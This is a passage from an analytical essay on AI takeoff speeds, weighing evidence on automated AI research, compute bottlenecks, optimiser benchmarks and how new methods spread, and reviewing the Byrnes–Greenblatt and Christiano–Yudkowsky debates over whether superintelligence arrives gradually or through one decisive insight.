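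It is not very reassuring that 9% is below the 15% threshold, for two reasons. First, the 9% is an average, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earlier ones. Second, the 15% assumes that efficiency improves 3× a year. If it improves 10× a year and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% exceeds. However, research effort may recently have grown much faster than 3× a year, because companies have begun to use so much AI in research, and that would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

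Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation a very loose first draft. They see several ways an acceleration might slow to a stop, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and to training that never led directly to a product. If automation gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for testing ideas.

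Cheaper experiments don't fully solve this, because many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said this happened with many software innovations. Ho adds that the benefits of some techniques don't appear in small models. For example, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2.

The severity of the bottleneck depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Greenblatt suggests one way AI might reduce the number of experiments needed. Developers could train a system on the results of a great many small machine-learning projects until it predicted outcomes as well as the best human researchers, then run only the experiments it rated most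 highly. He concedes that data on large projects, which matter most, would be harder to get.

Ho discusses other ways around the bottleneck. Researchers might find a method that works far better at the current scale, or many small improvements that add up. He thinks both are probably hard, since people would otherwise have found them already, but a large population of very capable AI researchers might succeed. AI systems might also create better data, such as better tasks for reinforcement learning, and so improve their successors without larger training runs. Finally, a company whose AI became more useful could earn more and buy more chips. This last route works, but it is slower and no longer depends on software alone.

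A different bottleneck appears if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them a hundredfold and can't improve the other, the total falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the remaining part. They think growth spurts are very likely, and they expect the largest gains where a program can quickly check whether a change worked, which is easier when engineers are reducing the compute needed to run a model than when they are designing a new architecture.

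This matters for brain-level efficiency because the brain's greatest advantage is learning new things from little data. AI systems might become very good at reducing the compute needed to reach a benchmark score but remain poor at inventing a method that learns efficiently in unfamiliar settings. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible, though they add that a system built for narrow optimisation might come across such a method.

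### What AI has contributed so far

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also collects figures for how much AI already helps with research. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

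Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's staff wrote code themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. AI use has also grown quickly at OpenAI. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) puts the median researcher's use at almost nothing in February 2026 and around $600 a day by late August, with most of the increase after July.

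These figures measure how much AI the researchers use and how much code they produce, not how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, even though its staff report a fourfold gain in their own productivity. The staff may be overestimating the gain, as people often do. If they aren't, something else is limiting the research, and compute for experiments is an obvious candidate.

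The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives a more direct test. According to The Decoder, contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, an average of a little over 4% per step. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, on each 1% improvement. Most of that time goes on ideas that fail. At this rate, one person could double the training speed in about 1,100 hours.

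METR then gave six AI models the same task and up to $10,000 each, starting from the record set in March 2026. So far, the models have made only small contributions. Large gains were unlikely, because that budget would have bought only about a 4% improvement from people, and the contestants had already made the easier improvements. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems can already replace the people who find new training methods.

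*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot quickly picks the low fruit it can reach and leaves the rest to people. Similarly, an agent working on an algorithm may make rapid gains at first and then very few, however long it runs. Impressive early results therefore wouldn't show that AI could sustain that pace. Better agents can find harder improvements, though, so the amount left for people should shrink over time.

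In a study METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. Much of the evidence above is newer than those forecasts.

### Ten years of progress in one

Greenblatt expects a much larger acceleration once AI can do all the research. His median estimate, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, is that software alone would increase effective compute by about six orders of magnitude in the first year. At 3× a year, that gain would take twelve and a half years, and even five orders of magnitude would take ten and a half. At 10× a year, they would take six and five years. At the pace Greenblatt describes, AI systems would close the 500-fold gap in five to six months.

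Ho is much more sceptical, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude in a year.

None of this requires a sudden jump. If each improvement were as small as the average step in the NanoGPT speedrun, a hundred-thousandfold gain would take about 270 improvements, or one every day or two if they were spread over a year. Efficiency would rise smoothly with each improvement, but the best available system would make a decade's progress between one January and the next. Greenblatt can therefore reject Byrnes's idea of a single decisive insight and still expect the world to have very little time to react.

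He also describes a slower possibility, in which research is badly short of compute. A fully automated company might then improve its software only two or three times as fast as it did with human staff, and diminishing returns might soon reduce that speed-up. From a starting rate of 3× a year, a twofold speed-up would close the 500-fold gap in a little under three years, and a threefold one in a little under two.

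## How new ideas enter mainstream models

Progress stays gradual if developers can find, check and adopt improvements one at a time. They might also adopt a big idea in stages, starting with a weak version. But the idea could instead fail the early tests that companies use to choose what to develop, then reappear later in a much stronger form.

### Testing on a ladder of models

Companies can't afford to try every idea in a full-sized model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first reasoning model, describes testing ideas instead on a "scaling ladder", a family of eight models with the same overall design. The smallest has 365 million active parameters (those used for each token), and the largest has 35.6 billion. Researchers make a change at several sizes, keep the amount of training text per active parameter constant, and compare the results with the unchanged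 baseline.

To find the compute-equivalent gain, researchers fit a curve to the baseline's losses and use it to estimate how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the changed model. Repeating this at larger model sizes shows whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale. Microsoft AI finds that apparent benefits often shrink, so it wants evidence from several sizes before it accepts a change. Accepted changes become part of the next baseline, against which later ideas are tested.

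A design can save FLOP but still be rejected because it takes longer to train. Microsoft AI's model alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones, whereas many models use experts in every layer. One version of the more common layout had a gain of 1.03 per FLOP but only 0.82 when measured in training time on the company's machines, so the company kept its own layout. Engineers have often spent years speeding up the code for established designs, so measuring by time puts new designs at a disadvantage. For this reason, Microsoft AI usually measures gains per FLOP.

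### Where ideas fail

Many claimed gains disappear when someone tunes the baseline properly. Optimisers are the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. AdamW had long been the standard choice, and papers typically claimed that newer optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimisers on four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

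For the three smaller model sizes, the researchers tuned each optimiser separately. They changed one setting at a time, keeping each change that noticeably lowered the loss, until no further change helped. After this tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4× as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best ones were only about 1.1× as fast, and the advantage no longer showed up in test scores. Muon, one of the leading new optimisers, averaged 66.98% on ten tests, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

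Many of the earlier papers had run AdamW with poor settings copied from the recipe for GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed gains.

Small tuning mistakes matter a lot because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that the exponent on compute in a scaling law may be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% (0.02 / 0.05) in estimated compute.

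Their own results are more favourable to the new optimisers. When they used formulas to adjust the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the model, Muon and two related optimisers stayed about 1.4× faster than AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong formulas, the advantage quickly vanished. So the decline that Wen and colleagues found may come partly from the settings they used for their largest models, which they extrapolated from smaller ones. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW.

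*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon and SOAP, a related new optimiser, also consistently beat AdamW in larger runs, with models of several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens of text. Wen's team had predicted from fitted curves that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters if both were trained on only the Chinchilla amount of text.

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon treats the parameters of a layer as a matrix and evens out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon's inventors described it in a 2024 blog post. The next year, according to *MuonAll* (2025), another team added weight decay, corrected the size of the adjustments, and used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek (2026) then used Muon for its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters.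 A later DeepSeek model applies Muon separately to each part of the attention mechanism, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites two competing models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, as further evidence that this works better. Muon went from a blog post to some of the largest open models in about two years, which is good evidence that it works at that scale but doesn't show how much compute it saves.

Claims about improvements to Muon have the same weakness as the older claims about AdamW's rivals. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a new way of applying weight decay that seemed to give a 1.52× gain, but the gain fell to 1.03× after she tuned both versions. The remaining advantage in loss grew by about 40% as the models went from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, although these are tiny models and she had only one training run per setting at the two larger sizes. If the trend is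 real, a company that tested only the smallest model would discard a method that becomes more useful with scale.

A method may also need better code before it is useful in practice. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image classifiers. Muon always won when both had the same data. When both had the same training time, AdamW did better on the language models because the standard Muon code took more than half of that time. Earlier work cited by Wen's team suggests a good implementation can reduce the overhead to less than 10%.

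Other ideas work in small networks but become unstable in deep ones. Hyper-connections, for example, give a model several parallel streams that carry information between layers, and mix the streams at every layer. If the mixing amplified a signal by 10% each time, sixty layers would make it about 300 times stronger. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It fixed this by requiring the mixing weights to be non-negative and each row and column of the weight matrix to add up to 1, which prevents mixing from amplifying the signal, however many layers there are. DeepSeek uses the fixed version in V4.

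### Attention

Attention began as an addition to the kind of network it later replaced. In early 2014, neural translation systems processed a sentence one word at a time and encoded it as a fixed-length list of numbers, from which they produced the translation. They did badly on long sentences. That September, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added a mechanism that let the system use the original words while translating and give more weight to the relevant ones. The rest of the network still processed the words in order.

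Over the next three years, researchers also began using attention to relate words within a single text. In June 2017 a team at Google dropped word-by-word processing and built the Transformer around attention. Its larger version had 213 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 800 times as many as the larger 2017 Transformer.

Attention was already useful in 2014, so people had a reason to keep working on it. The Transformer was also better from the start, but much of its advantage over LSTMs appeared only at larger scales. The benefit therefore came gradually, as companies built bigger clusters. An invention made today that scaled equally well could deliver most of its gain much sooner, because the clusters already exist.

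### Reasoning training and the speed of copying

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar abilities. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to have caught up while using less training compute.

With o1, OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, but it had not published the full method. The programmer Malte Skarupke, in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, calls o1 an existence proof and thinks others followed quickly because there turned out to be many ways to do the same thing. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Skarupke considers GRPO a real but modest improvement over a standard method from 2017.

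DeepSeek could also build on V3, a 671-billion-parameter model it had already trained. According to Wen's team, pre-training made up more than 95% of V3's cost, and the reinforcement learning for R1 cost far less. A rival can copy a new idea quickly when the idea is a cheap extra stage on top of a model the rival already has.

Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training gave roughly a 10× gain on some benchmarks, which is very large for one innovation. But if algorithmic progress is normally 3× a year, that gain equals only about two years of progress. Even at 1.3× a year, it equals just under nine, which is below the ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The estimate counts only training compute, and reasoning models also use much more compute when they answer.

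That extra computation has made other ideas more valuable. DeepSeek designed V4's attention mechanism partly because long reasoning had come to require so much computation. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for storing earlier tokens.

In mid-2026, DeepSeek estimated from reasoning benchmarks that its own V4 model trailed the best closed models by about three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, so the lag in practical work may be close to six months or longer. The comparison covers only released models, and closed companies may have better unreleased ones.

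The lag in capability is different from the time an idea takes to spread. A rival may understand a method but lack the chips to use it at full scale, or it may distil a competitor's model without learning how the competitor trained it. Microsoft AI reports that it did not distil other companies' models, but it took its pattern of attention layers from Google's Gemma 3 and the design of its expert layers from NVIDIA, both of which are public.

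### Does a weaker version come first?

These cases fit Christiano's view that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. In a 2018 essay, he argued that companies would sell the slightly worse system because it would already be enormously useful, and that the world would change before the stronger one arrived. As a test, he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

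Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology, so a small change in design seems to have made an immense difference. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select for skill with technology. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, went through this essay in 2021 and then debated it with Christiano. He agreed that a precursor nearly always exists, but thought it often doesn't matter. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a version that almost could. With AI, the slightly worse system's results may not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up.

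He mainly objected to the assumption that a system with 95% of the technology will produce a large share of the effect. He asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo added little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in computer Go.

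He also thought that weaker AI could have little economic effect for reasons unrelated to its abilities. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if the delays come from other steps, and self-driving cars don't help if regulators keep them off the road. Economic output might therefore keep growing at its usual rate until a far more capable system appeared.

Yudkowsky didn't accept Christiano's answer about evolution either. He argued that because natural selection got from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans by changing a fairly small number of genes, some small design change must be able to produce much broader abilities. In his view, the fact that evolution had different aims doesn't show that AI developers will find a smoother path. He did allow that systems made of large stacks of Transformer layers might follow such a path to some extent.

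Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's conclusion requires a weaker version to be useful enough for someone to pay for it, not merely to exist. Yudkowsky's business examples are less convincing. Customers may all choose the slightly better shop even when its competitor's technology is nearly as good, so a company's market value is a poor measure of what its technology can do. Attention and reasoning training both met Christiano's condition, since early versions improved results that people already cared about. But both were added to neural networks already in use, so they are easy cases for Christiano's argument.

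### A new paradigm that branches off late

Some sceptics think LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and must be far away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that the new paradigm may not have to be very different from the current one. He compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs and Transformers. Even if they are right, AGI might share most of its ancestry with today's models.

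To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time can be expected to last about as long again. The Transformer is nine years old, so the next invention of that importance should take about nine more. Modern deep learning dates from around 2010, which gives sixteen. In a simple version of the rule, the chance that nothing has happened after another t years is

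a / (a + t),

where a is the number of years since the last such invention. This chance falls to one half when t equals a, and to three quarters when t is a third of a. There is therefore a 25% chance of a new Transformer-sized invention within three years and of one on the scale of deep learning within a little over five, in line with Alexander's figures. He thinks it could happen faster, because AI has many more researchers than it used to.

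This forecast is very rough and depends on what counts as a paradigm. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as one, the same rule gives a median wait of only two years.

Alexander also argues that companies could switch to a new paradigm quickly. Transformers took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat. They have little reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving with scale. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had, after which progress would continue from where LLMs left off at about the same rate.

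There are many proposals for making models more efficient. Skarupke mentions state-space models, which carry a compressed summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every word, and several forms of attention that need less computation. He writes that the big models don't really use them yet, though NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 already combines state-space layers with attention. He expects the next big advance to have been in development for years when it arrives.

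Alexander gives a good reason to think that a new paradigm needn't cause a long delay, but less reason to think that it would start at the level where LLMs stopped. A much more efficient method might start well above that level if companies could immediately apply to it the compute they now use for LLMs.

### A method that looks worthless at first

A new method would be hardest to absorb gradually into mainstream models if it had little in common with LLMs and seemed useless until it overtook them. Byrnes expects the decisive insight to come from a separate line of research roughly like this.

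Such a method would do badly on Microsoft AI's ladder. The company judges changes mainly by how well a model predicts unseen text from nearly 40 collections, with coding making up half of the score. A system that learns by acting in a simulated world might not produce a score, and one that predicted text poorly would have a gain below 1.

However, researchers can recognize a good method that scores poorly at a small scale if they test it at several sizes. Suppose a new method is ten times less efficient than a Transformer at 10^18 FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM, by about 2.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. It would match the Transformer at around 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute used for Grok 4. At Grok 4's scale, it would be about 250 times more efficient. Researchers could see its relative efficiency rise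 from 0.1 to 0.24 to 0.6 before the method was useful, and a large company could then move to a full-sized run very quickly. A 250× gain equals five years of progress at 3× a year, or about 21 years at 1.3× a year.

Machine translation is a partial precedent. Before 2014, the best systems relied on large tables of phrases and many hand-designed parts. Neural networks worked quite differently, and within about two years Google was using them in its translation service. But they had shown some value before they replaced the older systems, since in 2014 researchers were already using them inside those systems to score phrases and rerank translations. Greenblatt expects developers to combine a more powerful AI method with LLMs in much the same way while the new method is still immature.

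That may be impossible if the new method can't exchange anything useful with an LLM. Companies would then have no profits or benchmark scores to attract them to it, and its development would depend on people with small budgets who believed in it anyway. If Alexander is right that companies avoid new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, they could neglect the method for years. Meanwhile, they would keep buying chips that it could eventually use.

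However, a method with brain-level efficiency should be unusually easy to notice in small experiments, because its advantage is that it needs little data or computation. If it could learn from text, it should far exceed the 12.9× data saving achieved in NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest open to anyone with a modest cluster.

But it might need training comparable to a human childhood before it could do anything that such a contest measures. If a human upbringing takes 10^24 FLOP, the working figure here, a test run with 10^22 FLOP would correspond to the first four months of life. A four-month-old baby has already learned a great deal about faces, voices and moving objects, but would score nothing on a school science test.

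## The case for one decisive insight

Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* starts with the human brain and ends with a small group building a superintelligence before most people have heard of its method. Each step relies on the earlier ones, so anyone who rejects an early step has little reason to accept the numbers at the end.

### The cortex as proof that the algorithm exists

The cortex is the brain's outer layer, which people need for vision, language, planning and reasoning. Byrnes describes it as 100 million copies of roughly the same unit, each with about six layers of neurons. He thinks it starts out more or less random, and that one learning algorithm then fills it with a person's knowledge. Evolution can't have supplied that knowledge in advance, because people on the savannah never practiced science or rocketry, and later people learned both with the same kind of brain.

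If the case for one decisive insight is right, a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and nobody has found it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the neocortex do, and the simulations so far have no practical use. With a complete and correct theory, a programmer could build something that sees, talks and founds companies.

Greenblatt, in the comments, thinks the brain is far more complicated than an LLM, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch. Another reader thinks we already know most of what makes the cortex work, and quoted Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that AI research has uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. The reader added that several designs quite unlike the Transformer match its performance and none beats it by much, which suggests they share a limit that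 only scale can raise. But as someone replied, that limit could belong to the whole approach, and a cortex that works differently might not share it.

A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, suspects that the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the deeper structures. If so, developers could add the missing parts to an LLM, and the decisive insight would arrive as one more improvement to mainstream models.

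Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely wait years for a breakthrough that could have come sooner, so it may seem odd that nobody has found an algorithm worth so much money. He lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize. A short proof might exist and still take a very long time to find. These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered, but they aren't evidence that this algorithm is simple, so that claim rests only on the argument from the cortex.

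### What language models lack

Byrnes counts a system as AGI only if it could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He thinks LLMs will never do this, whatever data, training or tools developers add. He says he won't argue for this belief in the essay, and that everyone will find out quite soon whether it is true.

Byrnes thinks LLMs lack the ability to learn new kinds of work on their own. When a company wants an LLM to do a new kind of work, somebody usually has to collect examples, build practice tasks and train it further. Many AI safety researchers expect AI systems to take over that job. Byrnes expects a real AGI to learn without that preparation, just as a person gets better at steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours.

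Greenblatt doubts that the difference matters much, because an AI that can design and run its own training quickly and cheaply ends up with the skill either way. Using the example of running a restaurant, Byrnes said that people with high hopes for LLMs tend to imagine gathering thousands of emails and files from successful restaurateurs, or building a simulated restaurant. Human owners have needed neither, and the work may be slow, expensive, or impossible if the records don't exist. Greenblatt answered that a capable AI could probably manage a restaurant without such help. For harder tasks, he thinks people would also benefit from building training material for themselves, and that they do too little of it.

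A related dispute is about where LLMs get their abilities. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a July 2026 post, Byrnes argues that these abilities still come mostly from imitating human text, despite the growth of reinforcement learning. He originally wrote that, in theory, an hour of chip time spent on reinforcement learning should contribute orders of magnitude less than an hour spent on imitation. A reader objected that if a company splits its compute 80% to imitation and 20% to reinforcement learning, and the next hour of imitation would achieve so much more, the company should move compute back to imitation. The reader concluded that the two are probably about equally useful at the margin.

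One possible explanation is that imitation mostly teaches a model things nobody needs, while reinforcement learning directly teaches the skills developers want. If only a thousandth of what imitation teaches is useful, reinforcement learning could overcome a disadvantage of up to a thousandfold. Byrnes reworded his claim in response. The dispute matters because the more LLMs gain from trial and error, the closer mainstream developers already are to building the kind of learner he has in mind.

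LLMs might also discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help with the search only as software libraries and search engines do. That comparison looks weaker now that Claude, in Anthropic's tests, often picks a better next step in a research project than human researchers do. But Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care who made the discovery, since his argument is about what happens afterwards.

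### A learner that starts from nothing

An LLM becomes useful early because it imitates people. Byrnes thinks this also limits it, since it is unclear how imitation could take a system far beyond what people already know.

Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to have neither. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means rather than repeating his words whenever the same situation comes up. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, but Byrnes is confident that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar. He compares a brain-like learner to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also learned by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get from random moves to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get far beyond any human.

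Nearly all the work would therefore come before anyone outside a small field cared. LLMs lengthen the wait, because a new method will struggle to attract money and attention until it does something they can't. Byrnes thinks that shortly before superintelligence the field could look like probabilistic programming does today. That method wins on a few benchmarks and has some commercial users and enthusiastic supporters, but almost everyone else ignores it.

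His claim is narrower than it sounds, because he measures the remaining distance from the point where a system does impressive intellectual work that LLMs can't do. As LLMs improve, a system reaches that point later and has less left to do afterwards. A brain-like method could spend ten years getting steadily better at controlling robots, with specialists following its progress, and still count as "seemingly irrelevant" until near the end. By most measures that would be gradual progress, even if few people noticed.

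### Thirty person-years and one gaming card

Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system does something impressive, superintelligence will be between 0 and 30 person-years of research away. He puts the figure implied by *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs automate AI research, at millions of person-years. His upper limit for the delay is two years, but he allows that it could be zero, because a single training run might pass both points in the same week.

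AI systems that improve themselves could shorten this period, but his argument doesn't depend on them. He thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already have the general competence that matters. The finished system wouldn't know everything. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, for example, then spend a day reading and experimenting and understand it more deeply than any expert.

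Byrnes guesses that the gaming card would be enough both to run an AI at human speed and to train it from scratch. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute would be 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a fiftieth of the working figure for a human upbringing and close to the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range. Byrnes says his guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. He declines to defend it in this essay, but refers readers to an older post for some of his reasoning. He adds that LSTMs and Transformers turn compute into performance at different rates, so today's curves needn't apply to a new algorithm. That is true, but it doesn't show that a new algorithm would need less compute rather than more.

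In practice he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks. A human childhood takes far longer, so he assumes a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. This would come partly from faster processing and partly from many copies gathering experience at once.

### Naming the bottleneck

Byrnes thinks an AI that matched a person could quickly become much better than one. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in status, and let copies of it share what they learned. Gradualists in Christiano's tradition reply that developers could use all these advantages earlier, to make up for whatever a weaker system lacked. The first human-level system would then already be large, fast and heavily copied, and developers would have no easy gains left.

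Byrnes accepts that an easy source of improvement won't determine the pace of progress, because something else will, but he challenges gradualists to say what that is. It has to be slow to fix, and it has to let the system do impressive things that are clearly on the way to AGI while still keeping it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that fits. If researchers did get stuck on a detail, he expects them to find help among 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would become much easier to use once someone understood the brain's method in outline.

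Greenblatt's candidate is compute efficiency. A system a thousand times less efficient than the brain could still beat people at some tasks on a big enough cluster. To go further, developers would have to find a long series of improvements or wait for more chips. This meets all of Byrnes's conditions. Byrnes expects researchers to make the method efficient earlier, while it is still obscure. He argues that nobody would run a year-long training if a few months of engineering could make it much shorter.

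The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of how much work a thousandfold gain might take. At METR's estimate of 16 hours for each 1% improvement, a factor of 1,000 would take about 11,000 hours, or between five and six person-years, well under Byrnes's limit of 30. The figure for a new paradigm would surely be higher, since improvements get harder to find and the contestants can draw on years of published work about Transformers. But even a very long list of small improvements needn't take many person-years if each experiment uses little compute, though Greenblatt's bottleneck applies if each one needs a data centre. The estimate of 30 person-years therefore depends heavily on the guess about the gaming card, the part Byrnes defends least.

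### How many ideas the brain needed

Greenblatt also argues that a simple core can take a long time to discover. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern LLMs, yet researchers took many years to find them.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argued that the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts, each useful when it was added, because natural selection works by small changes and generally keeps only those that help. If there were twenty such parts, each hard to discover, researchers who had found half of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one that matched only an unskilled worker, and they would still have a lot of work to do.

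Another reader replied that engineers may not find the parts in the order that evolution did. Inventors developed the steam engine through cruder engines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. A rat's brain may also already contain every important idea. Evolution would still have needed much more genetic code to supply a larger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas a programmer could change one number and buy more chips.

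Byrnes accepts that partial versions of the algorithm will exist. He thinks they won't impress anyone, because a system that lacks an essential part can't do anything that LLMs don't already do. He doesn't expect developers to add useful pieces to LLMs either. The brain learns by prediction and from reward, for example, but LLM researchers already use both where they help, and he thinks the cortex is the only part they don't have.

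The evolutionary argument is good evidence that partial versions of the algorithm were useful to animals, but weaker evidence that they would be useful to customers. For example, an AI that learned its way around a new building as quickly as a rat might bring in very little revenue even if it were a major scientific advance.

A commenter on an earlier post by Byrnes expected brain-inspired reinforcement learning to develop as deep learning did, through better starting values, optimisers, architectures and so on. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote that the bottleneck could be 10,000 small things instead of one large one. He responds by referring back to his claim that intelligence has a simple core. The challenge therefore depends more on that claim than it appears to, and someone who doubts the claim already has an answer to the challenge.

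### Imitation and the climb through the human range

Even if the brain makes little use of imitation, developers could add some. Greenblatt suggests using 10^26 FLOP to train a brain-like system to imitate the best human data. He expects this to produce a useful but weaker system earlier, which companies would want because it would bring in money sooner.

Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. If Alice had a module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in the same context, she would probably learn less, because repeating him would take the place of understanding him. He expects any system that relies partly on imitation to be no better than an LLM. Greenblatt replied that in many cases LLMs do more than repeat words in the same context, since training on random computer code improves them in all kinds of other contexts. He also thinks people themselves learn a good deal from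 human examples, whether one calls it imitation or prediction.

The history of board games partly supports Greenblatt. Programs took many years to go from weak amateur play to beating the best humans at chess and Go, and some that used human games and rules of thumb became quite strong. AlphaGo Zero improved much faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt estimates that ten times the compute raised this kind of program by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times the compute.

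For AI systems in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where they match top humans. Gaining the same 5.5 standard deviations would then take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000 times the compute. How serious an obstacle that is depends on the starting point. If Byrnes is right that 2 × 10^22 FLOP is enough for human level, 40,000 times as much is 8 × 10^26, less than twice what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and a large company could reach it with chips it already had.

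Byrnes prefers to compare LLMs to the older Go programs, which played well but never reached the top level, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison implies a different future from the one in the essay. LLMs would first automate much of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. Byrnes calls the analogy imperfect, but it fits the gradualists' picture better than his own, in which superintelligence appears in a world much like today's.

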